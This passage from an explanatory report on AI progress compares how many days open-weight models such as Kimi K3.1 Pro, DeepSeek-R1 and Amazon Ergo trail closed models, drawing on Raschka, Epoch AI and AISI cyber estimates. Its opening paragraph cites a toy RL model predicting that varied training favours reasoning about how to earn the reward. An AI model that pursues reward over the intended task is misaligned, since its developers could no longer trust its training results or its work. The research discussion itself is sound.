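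Training on more kinds of tasks may also have a downside. A toy model of RL in *Physics of RL* predicts that greater variety favors reasoning about how to earn the reward, because such reasoning works in every environment while task-specific habits work in only a few. With enough variety, this reasoning can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. The prediction is not direct evidence about Kimi.

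### Did catching up get harder?

Patel and colleagues had predicted that companies would need longer to match a rival's model as RL budgets grew. Raschka (2026) tests this directly in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He uses another Artificial Analysis index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases.

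| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These figures count against the prediction, at least for Moonshot. The gap keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out, so by December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

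R1's 130-day gap is counted from o1-preview, though, which R1 easily beat in mathematics. Counted from the full o1 of December 2024, R1 was at most seven weeks behind, slightly less than K3.1 Pro's nine. K3.1 Pro had been on sale for 12 days before Moonshot released its parameters, and counting only to the start of sales cuts its gap to 52 days. On that comparison, catching up took about as long in late 2026 as it had for R1.

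Broader averages suggest that the gap has been fairly stable or has grown a little. In 2025 Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its own index of model ability, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and in 2026 it estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

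*How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot see. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the private tests may cover skills that open models lack. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release, which supports Patel and colleagues.

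Cybersecurity is one such skill. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, puts the gap at about twice Raschka's figure for general ability.

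Amodei's related prediction, that the period when several companies could make good reasoning models would soon end, has proved less accurate. Nearly two years after R1, four companies had models within five points of each other on Artificial Analysis's scores. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, K3.1 Pro had 55, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both had 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

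None of these comparisons isolates how much RL improved the models. If Moonshot and DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs, as US agencies allege, their short lag partly reflects how quickly a follower can copy the results of someone else's RL. But limits on chip exports may have lengthened the lag by keeping Chinese companies from doing longer training runs. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer than his figures show.
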